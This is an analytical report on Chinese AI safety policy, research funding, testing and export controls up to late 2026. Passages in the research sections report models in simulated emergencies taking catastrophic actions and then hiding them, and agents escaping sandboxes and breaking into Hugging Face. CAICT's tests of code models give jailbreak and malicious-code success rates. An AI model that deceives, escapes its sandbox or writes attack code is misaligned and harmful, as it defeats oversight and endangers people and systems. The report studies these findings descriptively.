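These experts have access to the leadership. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024. That July he told the World AI Conference that people would be "eliminated" by more powerful AI if they did nothing. Xue Lan of Tsinghua is an adviser to the State Council. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee for AI governance and has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction.

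The main evidence for their influence is timing. In Paris in February 2025, they presented their initiative, which called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. In April Xi asked the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The overlap is limited, because the initiative doesn't mention emergency response. "Early warning" (*yujing*, 预警) is also a standard term in Chinese disaster management, and the national emergency plan revised that February already covered AI, so Xi could have taken the phrase from emergency planners.

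An older text is more suggestive of experts influencing the leadership's wording. In 2021 an advisory body to MOST, which Xue chaired, published ethical norms under which AI should be "always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included the same principle in October 2023. The experts' wording came two years earlier, but many people outside China were using similar phrases.

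Experts have also taken wording from the leadership. In 2019 Fu led work on principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable, almost the same words the Politburo had used the year before. Experts who want officials to listen have good reason to repeat the leadership's vocabulary, so a shared phrase is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for weapons. The government also published an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia couldn't tell how officials would implement them. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published that October, Elmgren, Singer and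 Guest (2025) still saw obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence.

An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, had a similar experience in November 2025. Zeng co-led the committee's report, which proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments. But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, according to AI Safety in China. The experts can evidently get severe risks onto an official programme, but they have had less success getting officials to talk about them.

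### Shanghai, Beijing and the missing figures

The institutions with their own researchers are easier to assess by their output than by their spending, since none appears to publish a separate safety budget.

| Body | Sponsor | Money for safety | Safety staff | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Member institutions, with unspecified government support | None of its own | None of its own | Events and joint statements |
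| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | No public figure | No public figure | About a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database; tests and a safety platform |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Serves Beijing municipality | No public figure | No public figure | Apparently, evaluations of Chinese models |
| CAICT | MIIT | No public figure | No public figure | Regular evaluations and long annual reports |

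The Shanghai laboratory runs a Safety and Trustworthy AI programme and released a safety platform, Shu'an (书安), in 2026. It also builds the InternLM family of models, so safety work competes for resources with work on making models more capable. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9, TC260's working group on AI safety standards, so the laboratory's research has a short route into national standards. AI Safety in China reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting.

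The laboratory worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to produce PACEbench, a test of whether a model can break into computer systems. Earlier tests often gave a model one isolated weakness to exploit. PACEbench uses networks of several machines, doesn't tell the model which of them are vulnerable, and adds working defences. The seven models tested exploited some simple weaknesses but couldn't get past defences such as web application firewalls. In late 2025 the researchers concluded that current models weren't yet a significant threat. Such findings can become outdated quickly. The following July, agents running on newer models broke into Hugging Face.

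Much less is known about the Beijing institute, which Zeng directs. Singer and colleagues compare its role for the city to that of a national safety institute. Without figures for staff or spending, its opening is not evidence of new money, because a city can open an institute with a few existing professors and a website.

### CAICT's tests and its ranking of risks

CAICT has tested AI models since April 2024 and updates its tests regularly. For the 2026 round, companies registered their products, and CAICT scheduled tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The round covered products ranging from code-writing models to AI smartphones. Companies choose whether to take part, and CAICT omits names from most of the results it publishes, so customers usually can't tell which models did badly.

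The tests of code-writing models it published in 2025 do concern severe misuse. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. They refused fewer than 40 per cent of more advanced attacks, in which the tester disguises a forbidden request.

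Other CAICT tests show how *anquan* leads the same testers to examine political content. CAICT and Ant Group studied the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers, and found that 6 per cent of it touched on sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content security risk. A frontier safety researcher would look at the same text for signs that the model was planning to deceive someone. CAICT also tests for hallucinations, and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that all fifteen models tested hallucinated at rates above 10 per cent.

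In November 2025 CAICT published a method for deciding which risks the authorities should deal with first. It considers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is:

- High priority goes to severe, likely risks that current systems already show.
- Medium priority goes to problems such as data leaks from chatbots in some industries, which are likely but less severe.
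- Medium-to-low priority goes to loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence. CAICT rates the harm as very severe but considers it unlikely in the near term.
- Low priority goes to uses of AI that are still at the trial stage.

This is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors, but it works less well for research, which has to start before a danger is mature so that engineers have a solution in time. CAICT accepts part of this point, since it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. The report doesn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had earlier called these risks important.

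The ranking also predates the incidents of summer 2026. TC260 now lists deception and sandbox escapes as flaws in existing models, which should raise the priority of loss of control under CAICT's own criteria. A state-led safety benchmark announced that summer still concentrated on more familiar problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had begun building it, and gave data leaks and hallucinations as examples of the concerns it addresses.

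CAICT also works with companies on their safety efforts through the AI Industry Alliance. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to put resources into dedicated safety teams, test their models and support research on frontier safety. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how their teams were organised and what data they used for testing. The commitments might have brought new money into safety research, but they set no minimum spending and don't require companies to publish what they spend.

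### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI counts a paper if it studies a frontier model and authors in China contributed substantially. The count includes preprints, which may not have passed peer review. The topics include alignment, robustness, testing for dangerous abilities, and interpretability, which means explaining what happens inside a model. They also include watermarks and deepfake detection, which have little to do with severe risks.

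| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
| About November 2023 to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The last two figures come from Concordia's 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Conference deadlines can raise or lower the count for a single month, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier averages. EconoTimes also doesn't say whether Concordia kept the same definition of a relevant paper. Even so, a nearly fourfold rise in two years is too large for conference deadlines in April to explain.

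Concordia's focus on frontier models may account for some of the increase. A researcher who studied attacks on small image classifiers in 2022 and on chatbots in 2024 would be added to the count despite asking much the same question. The newer work would be more relevant to severe risks, but the researcher's interests would not have changed in the way the figures seem to suggest.

Concordia's counts of leading groups are also hard to compare across years. It named 13 key groups in October 2023 and 11 in spring 2024, when it began to require that a senior author had worked on at least three relevant papers in the past year. In 2026 it named 28, 20 of them at universities. If the threshold was still three papers, more groups would have passed it just because researchers were publishing more. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten, which is a large share for one institution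 but far too small to account for the growth in papers.

### Which topics researchers took up

In spring 2024 alignment was the most common subject, and few papers tried to explain how frontier models work internally. Several groups had begun to study "unlearning", in which engineers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tianjin University had built a test for traits including power-seeking and self-awareness, and researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had studied the misuse of AI in chemistry.

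Concordia's newsletters show how research topics developed after that, but they select notable papers, so they don't measure each topic's share of research. In the first quarter of 2025 they covered three papers on the inner workings of models. In one, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that parts of a model that handles both images and text respond to unsafe requests before the model answers. They used those parts to detect unsafe requests, which cut the success rate of attacks from 80 per cent to under 5 per cent.

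Another group, including researchers from Tsinghua and the Qi Zhi Institute, ran 14,400 simulated decisions in emergencies such as wars and pandemics. Many of the twelve models they tested chose a catastrophic action without any malicious instruction, then tried to hide it. Models that reasoned better were often more prone to deception. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu studied how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. They had people judge critiques of the system's answers, and critiques of those critiques, which was often easier than judging the answers directly. Current models did poorly at the same task.

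These subjects are far from the topics in the funders' calls, where "alignment" could mean agreement with the laws of nature. This difference is the clearest sign that research changed without a dedicated funding programme. University salaries, student stipends and general grants must have covered much of the cost, so the state probably still paid for research whose questions it didn't choose.

The new research has had less effect on how companies release models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The companies had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, including nine with results available by launch. The total includes old models, companies may test in private,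 and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure. But the firm also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model.

### Why the number of papers grew

Research on AI safety grew faster before most of the leadership's statements than after them, which suggests that the statements did not drive the growth. The monthly number of papers more than doubled between mid-2023 and early 2024, when the Party had said little about AI safety beyond the Politburo's single sentence and the October 2023 Initiative. Because research takes months, researchers had probably started many of these papers before the Initiative came out.

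The monthly count doubled roughly every 13 months from early 2024 to June 2025, and roughly every 15 months from then until April 2026. The data are too limited to show a real slowdown, but they show no surge after Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. State priorities may have helped in a less visible way, by making it safer for a professor to tell a department head or a grant committee that AI might escape human control.

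General growth in AI publishing could explain more. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that China is publishing more papers and that it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. To account for the whole rise in safety papers, Chinese research on frontier models would have had to grow nearly fourfold from early 2024 to April 2026. This is conceivable, since large models became the field's main subject in those years and Chinese companies released many open models that universities can study cheaply. Knowing what share of all Chinese papers on large models are about safety would settle the question, but Concordia's totals don't provide that figure.

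International research trends best explain the choice of topics. Chinese groups improved on Constitutional AI, a training method from the American company Anthropic. They also studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem OpenAI had popularized in late 2023. Some of the leading groups were partly foreign. Concordia's 2024 list included Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States. Chinese scientists who want to publish at the main international conferences also have a strong incentive to work on problems the reviewers consider important.

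Most of the growth in safety research probably came from the boom in large models, with many of the questions taken from foreign research. Leadership statements probably made the work more respectable, but they don't explain when it began or why researchers chose to study deception rather than, say, data leaks, which CAICT ranked higher.

### Little money outside the state

In Britain and the United States, private donors pay for much of the AI safety work done outside companies and universities. In his October 2026 ChinaTalk essay, Nick Corvino estimates that such donations total $250 million to $600 million a year across Western countries. He argues that independent safety work in China has "basically no money" and that this holds the field back more than any lack of concern about the risks.

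Corvino attributes the shortage largely to two laws passed in 2016. The Charity Law made charities register, publish their finances and accept government supervision. It steers donors towards causes the state approves of, such as health and education, which together received 62 per cent of donations in 2023. The law now also requires charitable work to uphold the Party's leadership, wording that EconoTimes dates to a 2023 amendment.

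The Overseas NGO Law limits foreign funding. Before a foreign non-profit, such as an American foundation, can give a grant to a group in Beijing, it has to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by Corvino, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad before the law, and came to depend on Chinese donors to the same extent in the years after it.

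Chinese charities also receive far less money than American ones, about $21 billion in 2023 compared with $557 billion. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67 per cent of the American total. Companies are less likely than rich individuals to support an unusual cause for years out of personal conviction.

Corvino is most persuasive about careers. A graduate in the West can join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that neither the government nor a leading company considers important yet. In China, a graduate usually needs a doctoral place or one of a few jobs at a state-backed institution, where someone more senior has already decided which questions matter.

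But the laws don't prevent Chinese donors from supporting safety research. Donors gave 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023. One-thousandth of that would have matched the highest estimate of what the four NSFC calls offered for safety between 2023 and 2026. Corvino counts 539 billionaires in China. None of them has created a large safety fund, perhaps as much because of their interests, or caution about a politically sensitive subject, as because of the Charity Law.

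Foreign organisations also have a legal route. According to EconoTimes, they can file a temporary project with a Chinese partner, as long as the money passes through the partner's bank account and the partner accounts for it separately. The partner takes on paperwork and political risk, so the route probably suits a university better than a new non-profit. EconoTimes also notes that the available figures don't show how much independent groups receive, so "basically no money" is an informed impression that nobody has measured.

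Concordia shows that some work is possible outside the ministries and universities. It hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, and in July 2026 it released the second version of a platform that monitors risks in frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. But one organisation isn't enough to give researchers a career path, and its survival doesn't show that a second could get funding.

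The growing number of papers shows that professors and their students can study AI safety without private donors. It is only limited evidence against Corvino's case, though, because it doesn't measure the work that donors fund elsewhere, such as independent checks on companies, policy research that criticises the government, and training for people who want to enter the field.

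## Which indicators distinguish funding, research change and regulation

No leadership statement explains the growth of Chinese research on AI safety, and almost nothing followed some of the leadership's most specific requests. The table compares the cases. The "first concrete response" is the earliest document or change that fits the signal and does more than repeat it, whether or not the signal caused it.

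| Signal | First concrete response | Interval | Legal rank or money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo sentence on general AI, April 2023 | Final generative AI rules, July 2023 | 11 weeks | Departmental rule | Looser rule than the earlier draft |
| State Council plan for an AI law, 2023 | None by December 2026 | Over 3 years | None | No general law |
| Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | TC260's first safety framework, September 2024 | 11 months | Voluntary | Guidance |
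| Plenum clause, July 2024 | The same framework, then an NSFC special programme | 7 weeks; 4 months | Voluntary; about 8.75 million yuan for safety topics | Possible funding, not repeated |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Draft ethics review measures, August 2025 | Just under 4 months | Ministry measures without fines of their own | Somewhat tighter rule |
| The same session | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | 6 months | Law, with no new duty for companies | No tighter rule |
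| The same session | NSFC guide, January 2026 | 9 months | 3–5 million yuan for a topic that includes robot safety | No clear change in funding |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | Agent policy, May 2026 | 8 months | Opinion without penalties | Guidance |
| No specific statement found | Companion rule, April 2026 | – | Departmental rule; fines up to 200,000 yuan | Tighter rule |
| No specific statement found | Safety papers rise from 6 a month in 2023 to 57 in April 2026 | – | No dedicated programme found | Changed research agenda |
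| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | TC260's third framework, September 2026 | 2 months | Voluntary | Too early to judge |
| The same speech | Draft AI export controls, October 2026 | 3 months | Licensing under trade law, in draft | Tighter control of exports |

No leadership statement was specifically about either of the two clearest changes, the companion rule and the growth in safety papers. Xi's five requests of April 2025 were the most specific leadership statement, and the only new duties for AI developers that followed in the same field concern ethics review.

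The speed of a response is no more reliable as an indicator than the speaker's rank, because officials who respond very quickly had usually started work before the leader spoke.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | What counts | Points to | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated wording | A lower document uses a phrase that was new in the leader's statement | Attention only | The phrase was already in use, or an office borrows it to justify something else |
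| Named agency with a deadline | One body has a specific task and a date | A coming rule or standard | The task is only to "study" or "speed up" something |
| Legal rank and penalties | A binding text adds a duty and a consequence for breaking it | Tighter rule | A high-ranking text that binds only "the state", or a duty on another subject |
| Safety topic followed by awards | A funder asks a technical safety question and then names the winners | Funding | "Safety" or "alignment" in another sense, or a call without published awards |
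| New body with its own budget and posts | It hires staff from a published budget | Funding, and later new research | A network whose members work for other institutions |
| Company behaviour and enforcement | Companies test, delay or withdraw products, and regulators act against those that don't | Tighter rule in practice | Companies act for commercial reasons, or regulators are policing content |
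| Changed mix of publications | Severe risks take up a larger share of research on large models | Changed research agenda | The whole field is growing, or researchers have relabelled old work |

Repeated wording is the easiest indicator to find and the least useful, because officials can quote Xi in support of whatever their office is doing. It is also hard to show that nobody in government used a phrase before he did.

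A promise with a deadline is better evidence than one without, because observers can check whether the agency met it. None of the reported promises of a general AI law in 2026 came with a date for a draft. Observers who watch only one bill can also miss other legislation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* summarises two essays by Zhang Linghan, lead author of one of the expert drafts, who argues that China's approach is evolving and hasn't stalled. She expects legislators to add AI provisions to laws they are already revising, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law.

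A document's legal rank is a weak indicator of regulation unless the document imposes a duty. The Cybersecurity Law's AI article requires nothing of companies, but several large companies' products were withdrawn after the companion rule, which ranks two levels lower.

A topic in an application guide shows only that funding is on offer. Without a public list of awards, even the NSFC's 2024 special programme meets just half of the funding indicator. For new bodies, the purpose of the spending also matters. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. It may well get a budget and staff, but its purpose is to help developing countries catch up in AI, so its spending would not count as funding for safety research.

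Companies changed some practices in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi. A company might take any of these steps to reassure foreign customers, so they would be stronger evidence of regulation if the authorities also acted against competitors that did less. In May 2026 Concordia had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, which suggests that more effort has gone into preventing misuse.

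The mix of publications has changed more clearly. In late 2025 AI Safety in China reported papers on whether agents can copy themselves, how to make a model forget harmful data, and how to defend against malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards. The state had not asked for any of this work in its calls for proposals. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit to Chinese safety researchers, describes an event where the work on display carried the logos of METR, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute to show what had inspired it. Those researchers were taking their questions from abroad, regardless of what Xi had said.

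### Four rival explanations

Work that began before the leader's statement explains more of these cases than anything else. An observer can check for it by finding the date of the earliest draft or plan. The generative AI rules, TC260's emergency guide and the list of AI projects that need a second ethics review all existed, at least in draft, before the statements that seem to have prompted them. Leaders can still influence a text between the draft and the final version, as the Politburo may have done in 2023.

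Sometimes an incident prompts the measure, or both the measure and the statement. The best evidence of this is a detail in the measure's text that could only have come from the incident. For example, the agent policy that followed OpenClaw mentions exceeded permissions, and TC260's third framework, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, mentions sandbox escapes.

In a podcast, Polk and Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China discuss a major security incident as the one thing that could change Beijing's position on open models. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, they think the government would shut off access and keep the details secret. Outside observers might then see a sudden restriction without learning its cause, and wrongly attribute it to the most recent leadership speech.

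Experts may also have shaped the statement. Sheehan and Singer describe one route, through TC260's second framework. Government technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei wrote it together, and its acknowledgements name them. Ten months later Xi used the framework's two risk labels in Shanghai. Experts outside such drafting groups seem to have less influence. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that academics were still debating AI governance intensely but that much of the debate had little effect on policy.

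The fourth rival, the economy, needs a longer look because two Carnegie researchers have built a general theory on it.

None of these explanations rules out a smaller role for the leader. Singer and Sheehan compare the AI Plus campaign to a "policy meme", a rallying cry that makes it easier for officials to find resources for projects that fit it. A statement on safety could similarly help an official get approval for a project they already wanted, though it wouldn't start the project.

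### Carnegie's policy cycles

Singer and Sheehan argue that leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy have driven Chinese AI policy since 2017. Leaders loosen rules to encourage growth when they think China is behind, and tighten control when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the period into four eras.

| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
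| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of around 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes; crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Some tightening, direction uncertain |

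The growing influence of the NDRC, China's planning commission, in the third era gives the theory a mechanism. The NDRC tried to have new regulations assessed for their economic effects, including on business confidence, which gave it a formal reason to object to strict drafts.

The softening of the 2023 rules fits this explanation well, but other evidence from the same years doesn't. CAC officials began to treat the filing almost as a licence in 2023, when confidence and growth were both low. Singer and Sheehan list the labelling rule as a signature policy of the fourth era, but the CAC published its draft in September 2024, about four months before R1 restored the leadership's confidence. Singer and Sheehan also offer a different reason for the lighter treatment of chatbots. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan spreads far less than a viral post.

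Their paper came out in July 2025, so later cases are a fair test of its theory. Since then the CAC has helped write both a companion rule with fines and an agent policy without penalties, under the same economic conditions and level of confidence. The theory can't explain why the two products were treated so differently. Sympathetic victims and an identifiable operator explain it better. The theory also no longer gives a single prediction now that confidence is high and growth is weak, and Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that this makes Beijing's next moves harder to anticipate.

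The theory explains little about research. Safety papers increased through both of the last two eras, and the money on offer in the NSFC's explainable AI programme fell by about half between the 2025 and 2026 calls, after confidence had recovered. The theory best explains how strict a regulator will be with an industry the leadership wants to grow, and explains less well which risks the regulator will choose to address.

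Confidence does help to explain one kind of control, because a government guards technology it believes is valuable. In 2025, officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek, and some of the company's staff reportedly handed in their passports.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry and MOST proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. In a Q&A explaining the proposal, the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it would guard against technology getting out of control (*shikong*) or spreading improperly. On AI, it referred to "inherent and derivative risks" and warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. Its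 stated aims were to prevent abuse, keep AI always under human control, and encourage open source and cooperation.

Almost all the safety vocabulary in the proposal matches that of Xi's Shanghai speech. Anyone who counted uses of *anquan*, *shikong* and "human control" would probably classify the proposal as frontier safety regulation.

Some of the proposed export bans address severe risks. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, they cover AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, and the technical criteria include escaping sandboxes and self-replication. The package would also ban exports of some technology for working with pathogens.

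Most of the AI items have another purpose. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, as set out in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as four Chinese models then did;
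- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

A model could therefore need a licence because it is unusually safe. That makes sense as a way to keep hold of China's best technology, but hardly as a way to contain dangerous models. The draft also restricts or bans exports of tools that detect AI-generated content, even though these tools help people defend themselves against deepfakes.

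How a company complies is an even better indicator. It needs a licence to send a restricted model's weights abroad, but not to run the model in China. It can also sell foreigners access over the internet, because the ministry doesn't treat that as a technology export. China would then keep the technology, but a foreign customer could still misuse the model remotely.

The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* interprets the draft as a tool of control and leverage. It argues that the controls on chip design and large computing clusters cover technology with no misuse risk, and that including solar and biotechnology in the same package suggests the aim is competitiveness. A legal detail in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) supports this view. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the rules on trade in technology,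 and lies outside China's separate regime for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications.

ChinaTalk sorts the AI items into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and notes that Xi linked the two in a 2020 speech. The draft would also let the commerce ministry block deals like the sale of Manus to Meta, because a change to foreign ownership counts as an export even if no code leaves the country.

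This work began before Xi's speech. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates the first news of talks between officials and AI companies to 7 July, ten days earlier. Officials were also considering whether to make leaks of Chinese model technology a national security offence. The United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on 12 June, which gave Beijing a precedent and a reason to respond.

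Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, so part of the policy is already binding, although the catalogue itself was still a draft when Akin wrote on 20 November. The policy's legal rank and named agencies indicate a serious tightening. But it is not a safety rule for most of what it covers, and an observer can learn this only by asking what a company must do differently.

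### Competing readings of Beijing's intentions

Analysts disagree about what the leadership wants, largely because they look at different indicators.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium believes that China takes AI risk seriously while rejecting the idea that its own progress is the problem. She and Polk were discussing the Chinese response to a call in September 2026 by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development. *China Daily* dismissed the call as a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer contrasts such remarks with the amount of regulation Beijing is planning. Planned regulation is a reasonable indicator for chatbots, where plans have become rules, but a weak one for severe risks, given what has happened to the general AI law.

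In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group uses the position of safety in Xi's speech as an indicator. She writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end and now give it a prominent place. She links the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier, an explanation similar to the Carnegie theory. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

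In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says that Xi referred explicitly to loss of control of AI for the first time, after raising the risk more generally at a Politburo session on future technologies in January. She still sees no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. The official English text of the passage on safety is more general still, with references to "abuses and malicious use" and to keeping AI under human control.

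McGuire, who handled AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, is much more sceptical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing wants safety talks as a way to get American technology. He writes that Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also cites China's record on arms control and its wish to close the gap with the United States, which he put at eight months. This is good evidence about whether China would accept limits in a treaty, but it has little bearing on domestic rules, which China can write without conceding anything to Washington. The delegation Beijing sends to the new dialogue agreed in September will be a useful check on his view.

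Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that powerful, cheap open models support China's diplomacy and its bid to write international rules through new institutions. The indicators for this are WAICO's membership and the audience for official documents. Xi's speech also supports this reading. He offered the training places for developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but the passage on safety contains no figures.

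China's treatment of open models offers a way to compare these readings. Graham Webster argues in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that limits on releasing open models would show what officials fear, because the government already has the power to impose such limits. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the options discussed in July went as far as barring public release. In October the ministries chose automatic licences for open-source technology and excluded anything already public. They evidently judged the danger smaller than the benefit of having the world build on Chinese models.

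That choice fits a leadership that is concerned about misuse but gives more weight to growth and influence. Another international initiative would be much weaker evidence of concern than a costly step that brings little credit abroad, such as requiring companies to test models they use only in-house for weapons misuse.

### What Xi's July 2026 speech should produce by mid-2027

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), delivered in Shanghai, calls for laws and regulations, and for systems of technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but names no agency and sets no deadline for them. Xi had used most of this wording before, so if the same phrases appear in next year's ministry documents, nobody will be able to trace them to this speech in particular. Any test of the speech's effect therefore has to look at money, duties and research.

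**Funding.** To count as a sign of funding, the NSFC's January 2027 guide would have to list a severe risk, such as deception or help with weapons, under its own heading. Funding for the safety topics should exceed the roughly 8.75 million yuan of the 2024 special programme. The national major programme's next call could show the same; its 2026 call came out in June. Another sign would be a published budget and job advertisements from CnAISDA or another institute. By the end of June 2027, an observer could see what funding the NSFC's main round offered, but not yet who had won it.

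A rise in the share of Chinese papers on large models that study loss of control would be a better sign of a new research agenda than Concordia's monthly count of papers, especially if the rise came from groups that had not studied the subject before July 2026. Concordia's count will probably rise whatever Xi said. If it keeps doubling every 15 months, it will reach about 110 papers in June 2027, so only a figure well above that, averaged over several months, would suggest a new agenda.

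**Rules.** Schaefer predicted in July that the speech would most likely lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and to stricter limits on what companies may release. By mid-2027 that should be visible as one of the following:

- a standard for the CAC's filing that tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks;
- a published draft of the mandatory agent standard that covers sandbox escapes and deception;
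- an emergency system with a named agency and a duty to report serious incidents;
- an AI law that the State Council promises to submit within the year, in place of another entry on "AI legislation".

TC260 had proposed eight agent standards before Xi spoke, so their arrival on schedule would be only weak evidence that his remarks led to regulation. The Jamestown Foundation thinks "tiered governance" of open models is possible. That would be stronger evidence if the tiers depended on dangerous capabilities and developers had to withhold the riskiest weights.

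If leadership statements lead to no new funding, research change or regulation, the premier's work report in March would repeat the call for monitoring and early warning, officials would promise to speed up legislation, and the NSFC's guide would again confine safety to robots or false citations. Companies might keep publishing safety tests for only a small fraction of their models. A few more voluntary documents wouldn't count as a change, since TC260 was already issuing them every year. An unpublished instruction to laboratories could still exist, particularly after an incident, and might show up only indirectly, for example if several companies delayed models in the same month without giving a reason.
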